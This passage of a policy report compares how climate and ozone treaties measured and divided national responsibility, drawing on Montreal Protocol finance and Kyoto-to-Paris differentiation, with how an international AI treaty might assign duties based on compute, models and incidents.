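The Kyoto conference asked the convention's scientific advisers to study the method further, and more than 40 researchers from 14 countries eventually worked on it in a group called MATCH. Their final report, *Results of the work on scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal* (UNFCCC, 2008), found that political choices generally changed the shares more than scientific ones did. Starting the count in 1990 instead of 1890, a choice that climate models can't settle, lowered the rich OECD countries' share by 6 percentage points and raised Asia's by 8. Counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels raised the OECD's share by 21 points and lowered Asia's by 14.

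Höhne, Blum and colleagues (2010), in *Contributions of individual countries' emissions to climate change and their uncertainty*, gave five modelling groups the same emission histories. The models differed less from one another than the estimates of past emissions did. The choice of start date changed a country's share by a factor of up to 2.2. Including or excluding land use and gases other than carbon dioxide changed India's share by a factor of two and Brazil's by a factor of five, mainly because of farming and deforestation. Höhne and colleagues wrote that they had measured "contribution", which is a matter of cause and effect, and that "historical responsibility" also requires a moral judgement.

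*A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) includes a table of each country's percentage of the world total up to 2024.

| Measure | United States | China | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming since 1850, all sources | 17.7 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Warming since 1990, all sources | 12.8 | 20.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
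| Fossil carbon dioxide since 1850 | 24.2 | 15.9 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Fossil carbon dioxide since 1990 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

The United States' share of responsibility for climate change is lowest when the count covers all warming since 1990, while China's is lowest when the count goes back to 1850. India and Brazil would prefer to count only fossil carbon dioxide since 1850. Each government can make a reasonable case for its choice.

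The disagreement is still limited. The main datasets differ by 14 per cent on total greenhouse gas emissions since 1850, but all of them put the developed countries' share between 49 and 51 per cent, partly because some errors affect every country alike. Shares also change slowly. *'Critical tool' launched to track national contributions to climate change* (2023) reports that the combined share of Brazil, South Africa, India and China rose from 17 per cent in 1992 to 23 per cent in 2021. The dataset behind that report, *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions* (2024), is public, as is its code, and offers two starting points, 1850 and 1991. A government that disputes its share can rerun the calculation and identify the step it rejects.

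Good emissions data have not made the United States, the largest historical emitter, accept a duty. Evans (2026) calculates in *World's biggest historic polluter* that it has emitted 542 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, compared with China's 336 billion. He published the figures because the US government had just announced plans to leave the climate convention.

### Candidate measures for AI

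Without an AI counterpart to the tonne of carbon dioxide, negotiators would have to choose from several substitutes, each with a large gap.

| Indicator | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of a developer's largest projects | Better methods that need less compute; how carefully the developer works |
| Compute on the territory | What a government could inspect or switch off | Who uses the machines, and whether for training or for ordinary customers |
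| Notable models by developer's nationality | Where the leading companies have their home | Models that companies keep for internal use; the difference between a harmless model and a dangerous one |
| Private investment | The money behind the industry | State funding; differences in prices and wages; money spent on safety |
| Downloads of open weights | How widely a country's models spread | Copies that users pass on; what people do with them |
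| Recorded incidents | Harm that has already happened | Everything that nobody noticed or reported |
| Measured dangerous capabilities | What a model could do in the wrong hands | Safeguards; models that no outsider has tested |

The last indicator, how capable a country's models are in tests, comes closest to measuring the danger, but it is the hardest to convert into a share of global risk. Even when tests show that a country's models are six months behind the best in cyber skills, nobody can say what percentage of the world's AI risk that country is responsible for.

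Incident counts have a different fault, which is that they can miss incidents developers don't look for. A developer that never searched its old records for break-ins like the one in Australia would appear to have had none.

### A comparison of five places

The widest gap between the United States and China is in private investment. China accounted for about 4 per cent of the two countries' combined total in 2025, according to figures that Cai and Guan take from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics.

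A state's share of AI activity depends on the indicator used. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI computing clusters found about 75 per cent of their capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China. But researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found that Chinese developers had narrowly overtaken American ones in downloads of new open models.

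| Indicator | United States | China | China's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 4% |
| Visits to the main language-model platforms, August 2025 | 93% of world total | 6% | 6% |
| Data centres on a commercial map | 4,438 | 369 | 8% |
| Capacity of surveyed AI clusters, 2025 | 75% of total surveyed | 15% | 17% |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 27% |
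| Downloads of new open models, year to August 2025 | 15.8% of total | 17% | 52% |

In the climate table, China's share of the two-country total runs from 40 to 62 per cent, depending on the measure. For AI, it runs from 4 to 52 per cent. The United States would propose measuring contribution by downloads, and China by investment. Averaging downloads and investment would make little sense, because they measure different things.

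The underlying counts are also unreliable. Cai and Guan report 4,438 American data centres from the commercial map and more than 5,400 from the AI Index, a difference of over a fifth. Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. A Chinese company that has obtained chips despite American export controls has good reason not to disclose them.

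The results are even less stable for the other three places. The Index counted 21 notable models from the EU in 2023, more than China's 15 and second only to the United States' 61. A year later it counted three from all of Europe. The risk from European laboratories is unlikely to have fallen sevenfold in that time. The Index takes its list from Epoch AI, which selects models for reasons such as record results or frequent citation, so a country can fall in the ranking because its researchers built ordinary models that year.

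The United Arab Emirates had three notable AI models in 2023 and none in 2024. Its computing capacity could still grow quickly because American companies run data centres there, and a measure based on where compute is located would attribute that growth to the Emirates. India also had no notable models in 2024, though its government has since reported a large stock of AI chips. In Epoch AI's survey, the EU, the Emirates, India and all other countries except the United States and China together held the remaining 10 per cent of computing capacity.

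Dividing by population would change the order again. Evans finds that past American emissions, divided by the current population, are about seven times China's and 25 times India's. In AI, the Emirates might come out worse than China on compute per head, since a few large data centres would greatly raise the average for a population of about ten million. Beynon and colleagues reject totals per head as a basis for sharing climate costs. If a country of one million people and a country of one billion had equal emissions per head, both would owe the same amount, and each person in the small country would pay a thousand times as much.

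The United States and China still lead after most of these changes. This is enough to decide which governments must take part, but not to decide that one should pay three times as much as the other.

### One model, several countries

Measuring a state's contribution requires deciding which activities to attribute to that state. For example, an American company could train a model in the Emirates on chips made in Taiwan and publish the weights. A firm in India could then alter the model and sell the new version abroad, and criminals in a fifth country could use that version to attack hospitals in a sixth.

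Climate accountants normally use territorial accounts, which assign emissions to the country where they occur. Consumption accounts assign them to the country whose people buy the goods, so a Chinese factory's emissions may count toward the American total if Americans buy its televisions. The choice makes little difference to past totals. Beynon and colleagues cite an analysis in which consumption accounts raise the American share by 0.3 percentage points and lower China's by 1.1, though the trade data go back only to 1990 and cover only carbon dioxide.

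For AI, the same choice could move a model's entire contribution to risk from one country's account to another's. The next table divides 100 points for the example model before anyone alters the model. It assumes that 40 per cent of its users are in the United States, 30 per cent in India, 25 per cent in the EU and 5 per cent in the Emirates.

| Rule | United States | Emirates | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
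| Where the training took place | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Who developed the model | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half to the site, half to the developer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Where the users are | 40 | 5 | 30 | 25 |

None of these rules assigns Taiwan any points, although the training could not have happened without its chips. Under the last rule, which is based on consumption, Indian users would oddly carry 30 points for a model that escaped from its developer during training, before any of them had used it. That rule suits misuse better, because the user's government can investigate the user.

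Responsibility for the altered version is even harder to divide. If the Indian firm used 1 per cent as much compute as the original training, dividing responsibility by compute would leave it with about 1 per cent. But if the firm removed the safeguards that had stopped the model from helping criminals, most people would hold it responsible for much more. They might also blame the American company for publishing weights that anyone could alter with so little compute.

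Measurement also depends on whether a state's contribution includes activity it controls outside its own territory. Some climate researchers attribute a colony's emissions to the power that ruled it, which increases the United Kingdom's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by 70 per cent. Beynon and colleagues calculate that this raises developed countries' share of all greenhouse gas emissions by only about five percentage points. A milder version of the same question arises when an American company runs an Emirati data centre under conditions set by an American export licence.

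National greenhouse gas totals exclude emissions from international aviation and shipping, which countries report separately. An AI treaty could not safely exclude models that cross borders likewise, because those that cross the most borders may be among the most dangerous.

It would be better to report each source of AI risk separately than to combine them into a single total for each state. The United Arab Emirates could report the compute on its territory, the United States could report the models its companies develop, and every state could report the misuse it discovers at home. Each report would trigger its own duties, so nobody would have to decide how to weigh chips against incidents of misuse.

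### From inputs to risk

Even if inspectors could record every chip, training run and download without error, they would not know how much risk each state creates. They would also need a damage function, a rule that converts an amount of activity into an amount of expected harm. For climate change, Brazil could take most of this rule from physics, which links emissions to gas in the atmosphere, the gas to trapped heat, and the heat to temperature. No comparable rule exists for AI, and two training runs of the same size can carry very different risks.

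A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs a year | 90 | 10 |
| Chance of a catastrophe in each run | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Share of all runs | 90% | 10% |
| Share of expected catastrophes | 31% | 69% |

If a treaty assigned duties in proportion to the number of runs, State A would carry nine tenths of them while State B created more than two thirds of the danger. The rule would also give State B little reason to improve its safeguards, because doing so would not reduce its share. Correcting this would require knowing the chance of a catastrophe in each run, and experts cannot agree on that chance even for the world as a whole.

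Better data would not solve the problem of measuring individual contributions when causes are shared. Extra carbon dioxide traps less additional heat as its concentration rises, so a country's measured effect depends on what the others have emitted. Höhne and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of a small change in each country's emissions, then scaled the results to add up to the total. This works because every country's small change has some effect. But if an American company and a Chinese company published equally dangerous models in the same week, attackers without access to one would use the other. Removing either model alone would make no difference, so each company's measured contribution would be zero, and scaling could not make the two add up to the total. A treaty could assign half the responsibility to each company, or all of it to whichever published first, but neither rule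 would measure their contributions.

Climate accounts also subtract the carbon that new forests absorb. An AI developer could claim a similar credit if its models found flaws in hospital software before criminals did. The claim would be fair, but nobody knows how many fixed flaws should offset the theft of one model.

### Who could keep the accounts

The UN now has a scientific body that might measure states' contributions to AI risk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who serve in a personal capacity, according to IT-Online. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. A week before the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, the panel published a preliminary report warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

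The panel could do for AI roughly what MATCH did for warming by defining a few indicators, publishing each state's figures, and showing how they change with the counting method. Its independence would help its credibility, particularly with governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing. But it has no inspectors and cannot make a company disclose an unpublished model, so its figures would depend on what others chose to reveal.

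Governments may not want it to rank states by their contribution to AI risk either. IT-Online reports that in the written consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A ranking would also invite pressure from the two states at the top, one of which already rejects UN control over AI.

The other candidates have better access or better data, but rivals would trust them less. The American and British testing institutes can examine models directly, but both belong to governments that would be ranked. Neither China nor the United States would accept the other's scores for its own companies, such as DeepSeek and OpenAI, as the basis of a treaty duty. Epoch AI is independent of both governments but relies heavily on public information. The developers know the most, but they also have the strongest reasons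 to make their own figures look good.

In a workable system, states would report large computing clusters and training runs, treaty inspectors would check the reports, and the UN panel would set the methods and publish the results with their margins of error. Compute is the best place to begin because AI chips and the electricity they use can be tracked through invoices and meter readings. Fossil carbon dioxide is the most reliable part of the climate accounts for a similar reason. Beynon and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 8 per cent for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, compared with 70 per cent for carbon dioxide from land use, and note that energy is a closely tracked commodity.

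Even then, negotiators would do better to use the figures to decide when obligations apply than to divide responsibility among states. A treaty could require licensing and inspection for every training run above a certain size, wherever it takes place, without settling whether China is responsible for 4 per cent of the risk or 52. It could set payments as a fixed fee per unit of compute used in those runs. The fee would be only a rough measure of danger, and it would have to be added to strict safety rules. But disputes over the amount owed would be about chips and electricity, which inspectors can check.

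## What delayed duties and paid assistance achieved in the ozone treaty

Even a fair division of duties achieves little if important states refuse to join the treaty. Easier terms may persuade them to join, but they may then never take on the same duties as other members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best available test, because developing countries received easier terms and most of their deadlines have now passed.

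### The same cuts, ten years later

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1987 governments agreed to freeze CFC production and then halve it, and in 1990 they decided to end it. Developing countries had to make the same cuts as developed ones but could make them ten years later, so the 1990 deadlines for ending CFCs were 2000 for developed countries and 2010 for developing ones. Under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, developing countries had no emission targets.

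Under the original wording of *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme, a developing country qualified for the delay only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, with each substance weighted by its power to destroy ozone. A country could increase its consumption during the ten-year delay, but only up to that limit.

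This ceiling was generous to populous countries. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have consumed 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a quarter of the 1.16 million tonnes that Down To Earth's *The road ahead* gives for consumption in 1986. The ceiling also drew a complaint at the parties' meeting in London in June 1990, where a developing country outside the treaty said that its consumption per head left it between the two groups, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

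Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced trade restrictions under UNEP's *Article 4*. Parties had to ban imports of the main substances from non-parties in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also had to list products containing the substances and then ban imports of those products from non-parties. A non-party could be exempted from the bans if the parties found that it complied with the controls. By June 1990 the 60 parties accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption, so an outsider stood to lose most of its suppliers and customers.

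### Why China and India stayed out

The 1987 text included the delay and the trade rules, yet China and India refused to join. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that they wanted industrialised countries to pay all the extra costs of giving up the chemicals. The Protocol contained only a loose promise to facilitate aid. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 per cent of its CFCs, and many developing countries thought those who had caused the problem should solve it.

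China and India had also invested in the industry. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. India feared that it would come to depend on substitutes it could not make itself. About two thirds of its CFC users were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find.

Other countries could not ignore their refusal, because demand for refrigerators was growing fast. According to Pfluger, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil was expected to double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four kept to the Protocol's terms. A ten-year delay alone would therefore have been dangerous, and it was not enough to persuade the two largest countries to join.

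### What governments added in London

In the London Amendment, reproduced in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), governments created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of switching to safer substances. For example, if a new refrigerator factory would cost $3 million with CFCs and $4 million without them, the Fund could pay the $1 million difference. The parties decide which categories of cost count as "agreed", which protects donors from open-ended claims. The money had to be additional to other aid. Parties also promised to take every practicable step to transfer the best substitutes under "fair and most favourable conditions".

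Some delegates wanted donors to pay for the assistance according to their consumption in 1986, which would have followed the contribution ground. Others preferred the scale the UN uses for its own budget, which depends mainly on national income. Governments chose the UN scale, although several rich states had cited the polluter-pays principle. They thus used consumption to decide which states could delay their duties, and capacity to decide which states paid. AI negotiators could likewise use a different ground for each duty.

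Developing countries also gained power over the Fund's money. Developing and developed countries each held seven of the fourteen seats on its first executive committee. If the parties could not reach consensus on a financial decision, it needed a two-thirds vote that included a majority of each group.

The amended Article 5 says that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the promised finance and technology. The climate convention uses similar words, but the ozone treaty adds a procedure. A country that has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The parties consider the case at their next meeting and may not start non-compliance proceedings against that country until then. A government therefore cannot excuse itself without explaining its failure to the other parties.

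The Chinese and Indian delegates said in London that they would recommend joining. China became a party in 1991 and India in 1992. The money was probably decisive, since both countries had refused the earlier offer of a delay backed by trade restrictions. But the import ban had begun only in January 1990, so it was just starting to have an effect. Pfluger thinks India joined both to get the aid and to avoid the sanctions, while China also wanted to keep its export industries competitive.

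The donors were cautious too. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The fund was to have up to $240 million for its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). One major prospective donor insisted that the arrangement not set a precedent for other negotiations.

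### What the money and the extra time achieved

Dialogue Earth reports that every country is now a party to the Protocol. Consumption fell by about 75 per cent between 1986 and 1995, before developing countries' first cuts were due, so the early success came mostly from rich countries. The results after the delay ended are a better test of differentiated duties.

By that test, the treaty did well. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, developing countries have completely phased out CFCs, halons and three other substances. Since 1991 they have eliminated about 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by ozone-destroying power. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.1 billion and the Fund had paid out $3.9 billion, or about $110 million a year. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. It paid for new equipment, national ozone offices,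 and training for technicians and customs officers.

These are the Fund's own figures, but a campaign group that criticises the Fund agrees on the present trend. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) finds developing countries ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, gases that replaced CFCs and do less harm to the ozone layer. Developing countries must end nearly all use by 2030, ten years after developed countries. The group worries, however, that production of these gases has exceeded consumption every year since 2014, and it complains that the Fund is not spending enough of its budget.

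### New emissions of a banned gas

The most serious known breach came after developing countries' extra time had ended. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Changes in the upper atmosphere might explain up to half of the apparent rise, but the rest suggested that someone was making the gas again.

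Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Earlier investigations had pointed to foam manufacturers. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had dropped back to roughly their earlier level.

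China had been under the same ban as everyone else since 2010, so differentiation did not make this breach lawful. Years of assistance had not prevented it, even though China had been the Fund's largest recipient. Scientists discovered the emissions by sampling the air, about six years after they began to rise, while the official reports showed nothing wrong.

The ozone layer could tolerate the delay in finding the extra 13,000 tonnes a year. They equalled only about 1 per cent of total consumption in 1986, so they slowed the recovery without undoing other countries' work. A comparable lapse with a dangerous AI model could do far more damage, because AI safety is often a weakest-link problem.

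Some emissions are still hard to explain. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region released about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that countries should have phased out for most uses by 2010. Factories may still use it as a raw material for other chemicals, so it is difficult to tell whether the emissions come from leaks at legal plants or from illegal production. In July 2026 the Multilateral Fund's executive committee decided to pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring (*Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026).

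### More than two groups at Kigali

In Kigali in 2016, governments extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced the earlier gases in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs barely harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Limits for developed countries began in 2019. Developing countries split into two groups for the first time under the Protocol, one on the same schedule as China and the other on the same schedule as India.

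The table, based on the current text of UNEP's *Article 5*, shows when each limit starts.

| HFC consumption allowed, as a share of the baseline | China and most developing countries | India and nine others |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2024 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2029 | 2032 |
| 80% | – | 2037 |
| 70% | 2035 | 2042 |
| 50% | 2040 | – |
| 20% | 2045 | – |
| 15% | – | 2047 |

India's group starts later than China's but eventually has to cut slightly more. In *Growing Apart*, Yang (2023) attributes the split partly to the two countries' industries. Chinese manufacturers exported air conditioners and refrigerators and began adapting as soon as another country proposed controls in 2009. Indian manufacturers sold mainly at home and had less reason to hurry. The available substitutes were also less convenient than before, because some were patented and cheaper ones, such as propane and ammonia, required changes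 to the appliances.

Countries chose their own group, which made agreement easier and meant China no longer had to move at India's pace. An AI treaty could also have several groups, but letting governments choose their own would be risky for safety duties because the least careful ones could choose the slowest schedule.

Countries in India's group calculate the baselines for their HFC limits partly from their average consumption in 2024–2026, eight to ten years after the deal. A country could therefore raise its limits by using more HFCs in those years. An AI treaty that based ceilings on the compute installed by a future date would similarly encourage countries to install more before then.

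### Whether AI duties meet the same conditions

The ozone treaty benefited from few producers, available substitutes, modest costs and a substance that scientists could measure. Pfluger doubts that other environmental problems will share these advantages.

Frontier models and advanced chips also have few producers. Suppliers could refuse to sell advanced chips to states outside a treaty, much as parties to the Protocol stopped trading in CFCs with non-parties. The Protocol's exception for states outside the treaty that obey its rules would be worth copying, especially if the wording covered Taiwan, which could not easily join a UN treaty. But trade limits lose most of their effect once a developer publishes a model's weights.

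Whether a substitute exists depends on the duty. A refrigerator factory could change its gas and continue to sell refrigerators, and an AI company can likewise secure its weights and continue to sell access to its model. Frontier training has no full substitute, because a country banned from it can use foreign models but would still lose the profits, expertise and independence it hoped to gain from its own.

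The cost of assistance should not be an obstacle. The Multilateral Fund's total payments up to 2025 equal about 1.4 per cent of private American investment in AI in that one year. A programme to train testers and protect a few vulnerable data centres could be similarly affordable, although contributions to the proposed Global Fund on AI would be voluntary. No fund could easily compensate a country for giving up a frontier industry, because nobody knows what the industry would have been worth.

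AI compares worst with ozone on measurement, because no test like air sampling can detect stolen model weights or an unreported incident. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI searched its own records.

The speed of the technology also matters. Ten more years of limited CFC use did a bounded amount of damage, but a ten-year delay in an AI treaty would cover many generations of models, and open models have recently trailed the frontier by only months.

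| AI duty | Could poorer states start later? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a licensing office or testing institute | Yes, while they host no frontier training | The office would have little to do at first |
| Routine reports on small computing clusters | Yes | Late figures cause little danger |
| Paying into a common fund | Yes | Other states can cover the difference |
| Urgent warnings about incidents | No | Victims need them at once, and a basic warning requires only a contact point |
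| Tests before publishing the weights of frontier models | No | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Securing the weights of dangerous models | No | One theft can harm every country |

Where a delay is acceptable, drafters could set a threshold, as Article 5 does, but they should not calculate it per head, because a country like India could have little compute per person and still host one of the world's largest training runs. The delay should end when any site in the country exceeds a fixed amount of compute or after two or three years, whichever comes first.

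An AI treaty would also need a different procedure for countries that do not receive the promised help. Under the ozone treaty, such a country can keep using the chemicals while the other parties consider its case. The parties to an AI treaty could suspend penalties in the same way, but until the help arrives, the country should have to stop hosting any model it cannot protect.

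## How climate treaties moved from fixed lists to self-chosen duties

Climate negotiators have tried both listing the states that must do more and letting each state decide what it will do. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for listed developed countries and none for developing countries. The countries that remained bound by their targets all met them, but they produced a shrinking share of the world's emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own target, and no committee can reject one for being too low. Almost every country joined, but their pledges fall far short of the goal they set together.

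### A list of countries with targets

At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties to the climate convention decided that its loose aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels was not enough. In the Berlin Mandate, they agreed to negotiate firm limits for the developed countries in Annex I and ruled out new commitments for the other parties.

Negotiators call this division of states into two fixed groups "bifurcation". In *'Dynamic Differentiation'*, Voigt and Ferreira (2016) call a division "binary" when only one group has a duty, and "bifurcated" only when both groups have duties of different kinds. Kyoto's emission targets were binary, while reporting under the convention was bifurcated because developing countries also had to report, but less often.

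The Kyoto targets covered 38 countries and the years 2008 to 2012. Together they amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 emissions, but each country negotiated its own figure. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent and Japan 6 per cent. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Iceland could emit 10 per cent more. Each country received allowances equal to its target. A country that emitted more could buy allowances from another listed country, or credits from projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. If its emissions still exceeded its allowances and credits, it would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent.

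In July 1997, before negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any protocol that limited developed countries' emissions without specific limits for developing countries in the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy. It did not bind the president, but the United States can ratify a treaty only with the votes of two thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

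The American refusal gave other countries on the list more power. The Protocol could take effect only after developed countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Without the United States, the others could not reach that figure unless Russia joined, and Russia did not ratify until late 2004. A treaty that depended on a short list of AI powers would give each of them similar leverage.

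### Full compliance and rising emissions

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) uses the final figures to show that only nine of the 36 countries that took part throughout, including Japan, Norway and Spain, emitted more than their targets allowed. Their combined excess was about 1 per cent of the yearly emissions that the Protocol capped, and they covered it through the trading system, so all 36 countries complied.

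This is weaker evidence of effort than it looks. As a group, the countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but Shishlov and colleagues estimate that 2.2 billion of this was "hot air", the surplus allowances of Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries. Their limits were based on 1990 emissions, and their industries collapsed soon afterwards. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the group would have beaten its targets by about 1 billion tonnes a year less. Adjusting for either factor alone still leaves the group within its targets, but adjusting for both leaves it roughly 0.8 billion tonnes a year over them. Shishlov and colleagues did not estimate how much climate policies had achieved, or how much production had moved to countries without targets.

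Canada had promised under the Protocol to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, but they rose. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave, and put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. He also complained that the Protocol did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the other parties could apply any penalty, so the binding duty and its strict sanction held only for countries that were willing to stay.

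Most of the growth in emissions came from countries without targets. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006, the year after the Kyoto Protocol took effect. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The Protocol relied on a list from 1992 that left the fastest-growing emitters outside its limits, though it did not cause their growth, since Asia would have industrialised anyway.

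The list was also hard to change. Singapore and Qatar became richer than many of the countries on it and still had no targets. Belarus volunteered for a target in 2006 and the other parties agreed, but too few of them ratified the amendment for it to take effect. In 2012 governments adopted another amendment with a second round of targets, which Japan and Russia declined to take on. The 2012 amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. A list of AI powers could go out of date much faster, because a country may acquire a frontier developer within a few years.

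### The road to Paris

In Copenhagen in December 2009, governments failed to agree on a treaty to follow Kyoto's first period. A smaller group of leaders wrote a political accord, which the full conference noted without adopting. The accord still separated developed countries, which would have "targets", from developing ones, which would take "actions", but each country would pick its own figures. China, a large developing country, now put a limit on the international record, offering to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent by 2020.

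Governments restarted negotiations in Durban in 2011 and reached a bargain, which Rajamani's *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016) explains. The next agreement would be "applicable to all", as developed countries wanted, and "under the Convention", as developing countries wanted. The second phrase implicitly kept the convention's principles. The decision did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities. Developed countries would accept that phrase only with a statement that it had to fit contemporary economic realities, which many developing countries said would amount to amending the convention.

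At Warsaw in 2013, governments invited each other to submit "intended nationally determined contributions" before the Paris conference. A contribution could be an absolute cut, a limit on growth or a plan for renewable energy, and the term did not specify whether it would be binding. Letting each state set its own contribution under common procedures is called self-differentiation.

Some countries wanted a middle course between fixed groups and free choice. Brazil proposed arranging states in concentric circles, with economy-wide emissions cuts at the centre and looser kinds of target further out. Developing countries would move inwards over time. Voigt and Ferreira, who had negotiated for Norway and Brazil, also mention a New Zealand proposal for "bounded flexibility" and a Swiss one based on countries' circumstances.

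In November 2014, the United States and China agreed between themselves to add the phrase "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle. Presidents Obama and Xi also announced their pledges together in Beijing that month. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's emissions would peak around 2030. All governments accepted the added phrase in Lima a month later and then in Paris. Rajamani reads it much as the International Court of Justice later did, to mean that a state's responsibilities change with its circumstances.

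### Different rules for different subjects

The Paris Agreement replaced the single division of states with different kinds of differentiation for emission cuts, money and reporting. Governments negotiated each of these separately.

| Subject | What every state must do | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts (Article 4) | Submit a contribution every five years and take measures at home to achieve it | Each state chooses its own target |
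| Finance (Article 9) | Nothing | Developed countries must provide money; others may give voluntarily |
| Reporting (Article 13) | Report on emissions and progress every two years, and accept a review by experts | Developing countries get flexibility and help where they lack capacity |

The principle itself appears in Article 2(2), which covers how states carry out the whole agreement. In a draft of 9 December 2015, three days before the talks ended, they were to do so "on the basis of equity and in accordance with" the principle, as OKFN Labs' comparison of texts shows. Developed countries thought this too strong and preferred to say that the agreement "reflects" the principle. Developing countries refused, Rajamani explains, because the Paris division of duties would then become the principle's definition, and they would lose the stronger version they had won at Kyoto. In the final wording,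 the agreement "will be implemented to reflect" equity and the principle. This creates an expectation about what states will do and lets each side keep its own reading.

Two paragraphs of Article 4 limit a state's choice of target, at least on paper. Under Article 4(3), each new contribution "will" go beyond the last and reflect the state's highest possible ambition. Under Article 4(4), developed countries should continue to take the lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, and the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards similar targets over time. This resembles Brazil's circles, except that no one decides when a country has to move inwards.

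The finance rules are closest to the older treaties. Under Article 9, developed countries "shall" provide financial resources to developing countries. The United States could accept this wording because the article describes the duty as a continuation of existing obligations under the convention. Some governments wanted to extend the duty to all countries "in a position" to pay. Many developing countries resisted, fearing that others would judge which of them could afford to pay and then pressure them. As a compromise, the article encourages "other Parties" to give voluntarily.

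A group of developing countries that included China, India and Saudi Arabia argued for two separate reporting systems until the end of the negotiations, but did not get them. All states now report under a common framework, with flexibility for developing countries whose capacity is limited. Experts review the reports and, where a country needs it, help identify what its administration lacks.

The reviewers may not judge whether a target is high enough. Governments assess their collective progress every five years in the global stocktake, but they do not assess individual countries there either. There is also a compliance committee, but it must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way, so it cannot impose anything like Kyoto's 30 per cent penalty.

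### From "shall" to "should"

The Paris Agreement nearly failed over Article 4(4). On the last day, the French hosts presented a text that governments could only accept or reject. It used "shall" for developed countries' economy-wide targets, which would have created a legal duty, and "should" for developing countries' efforts to do more.

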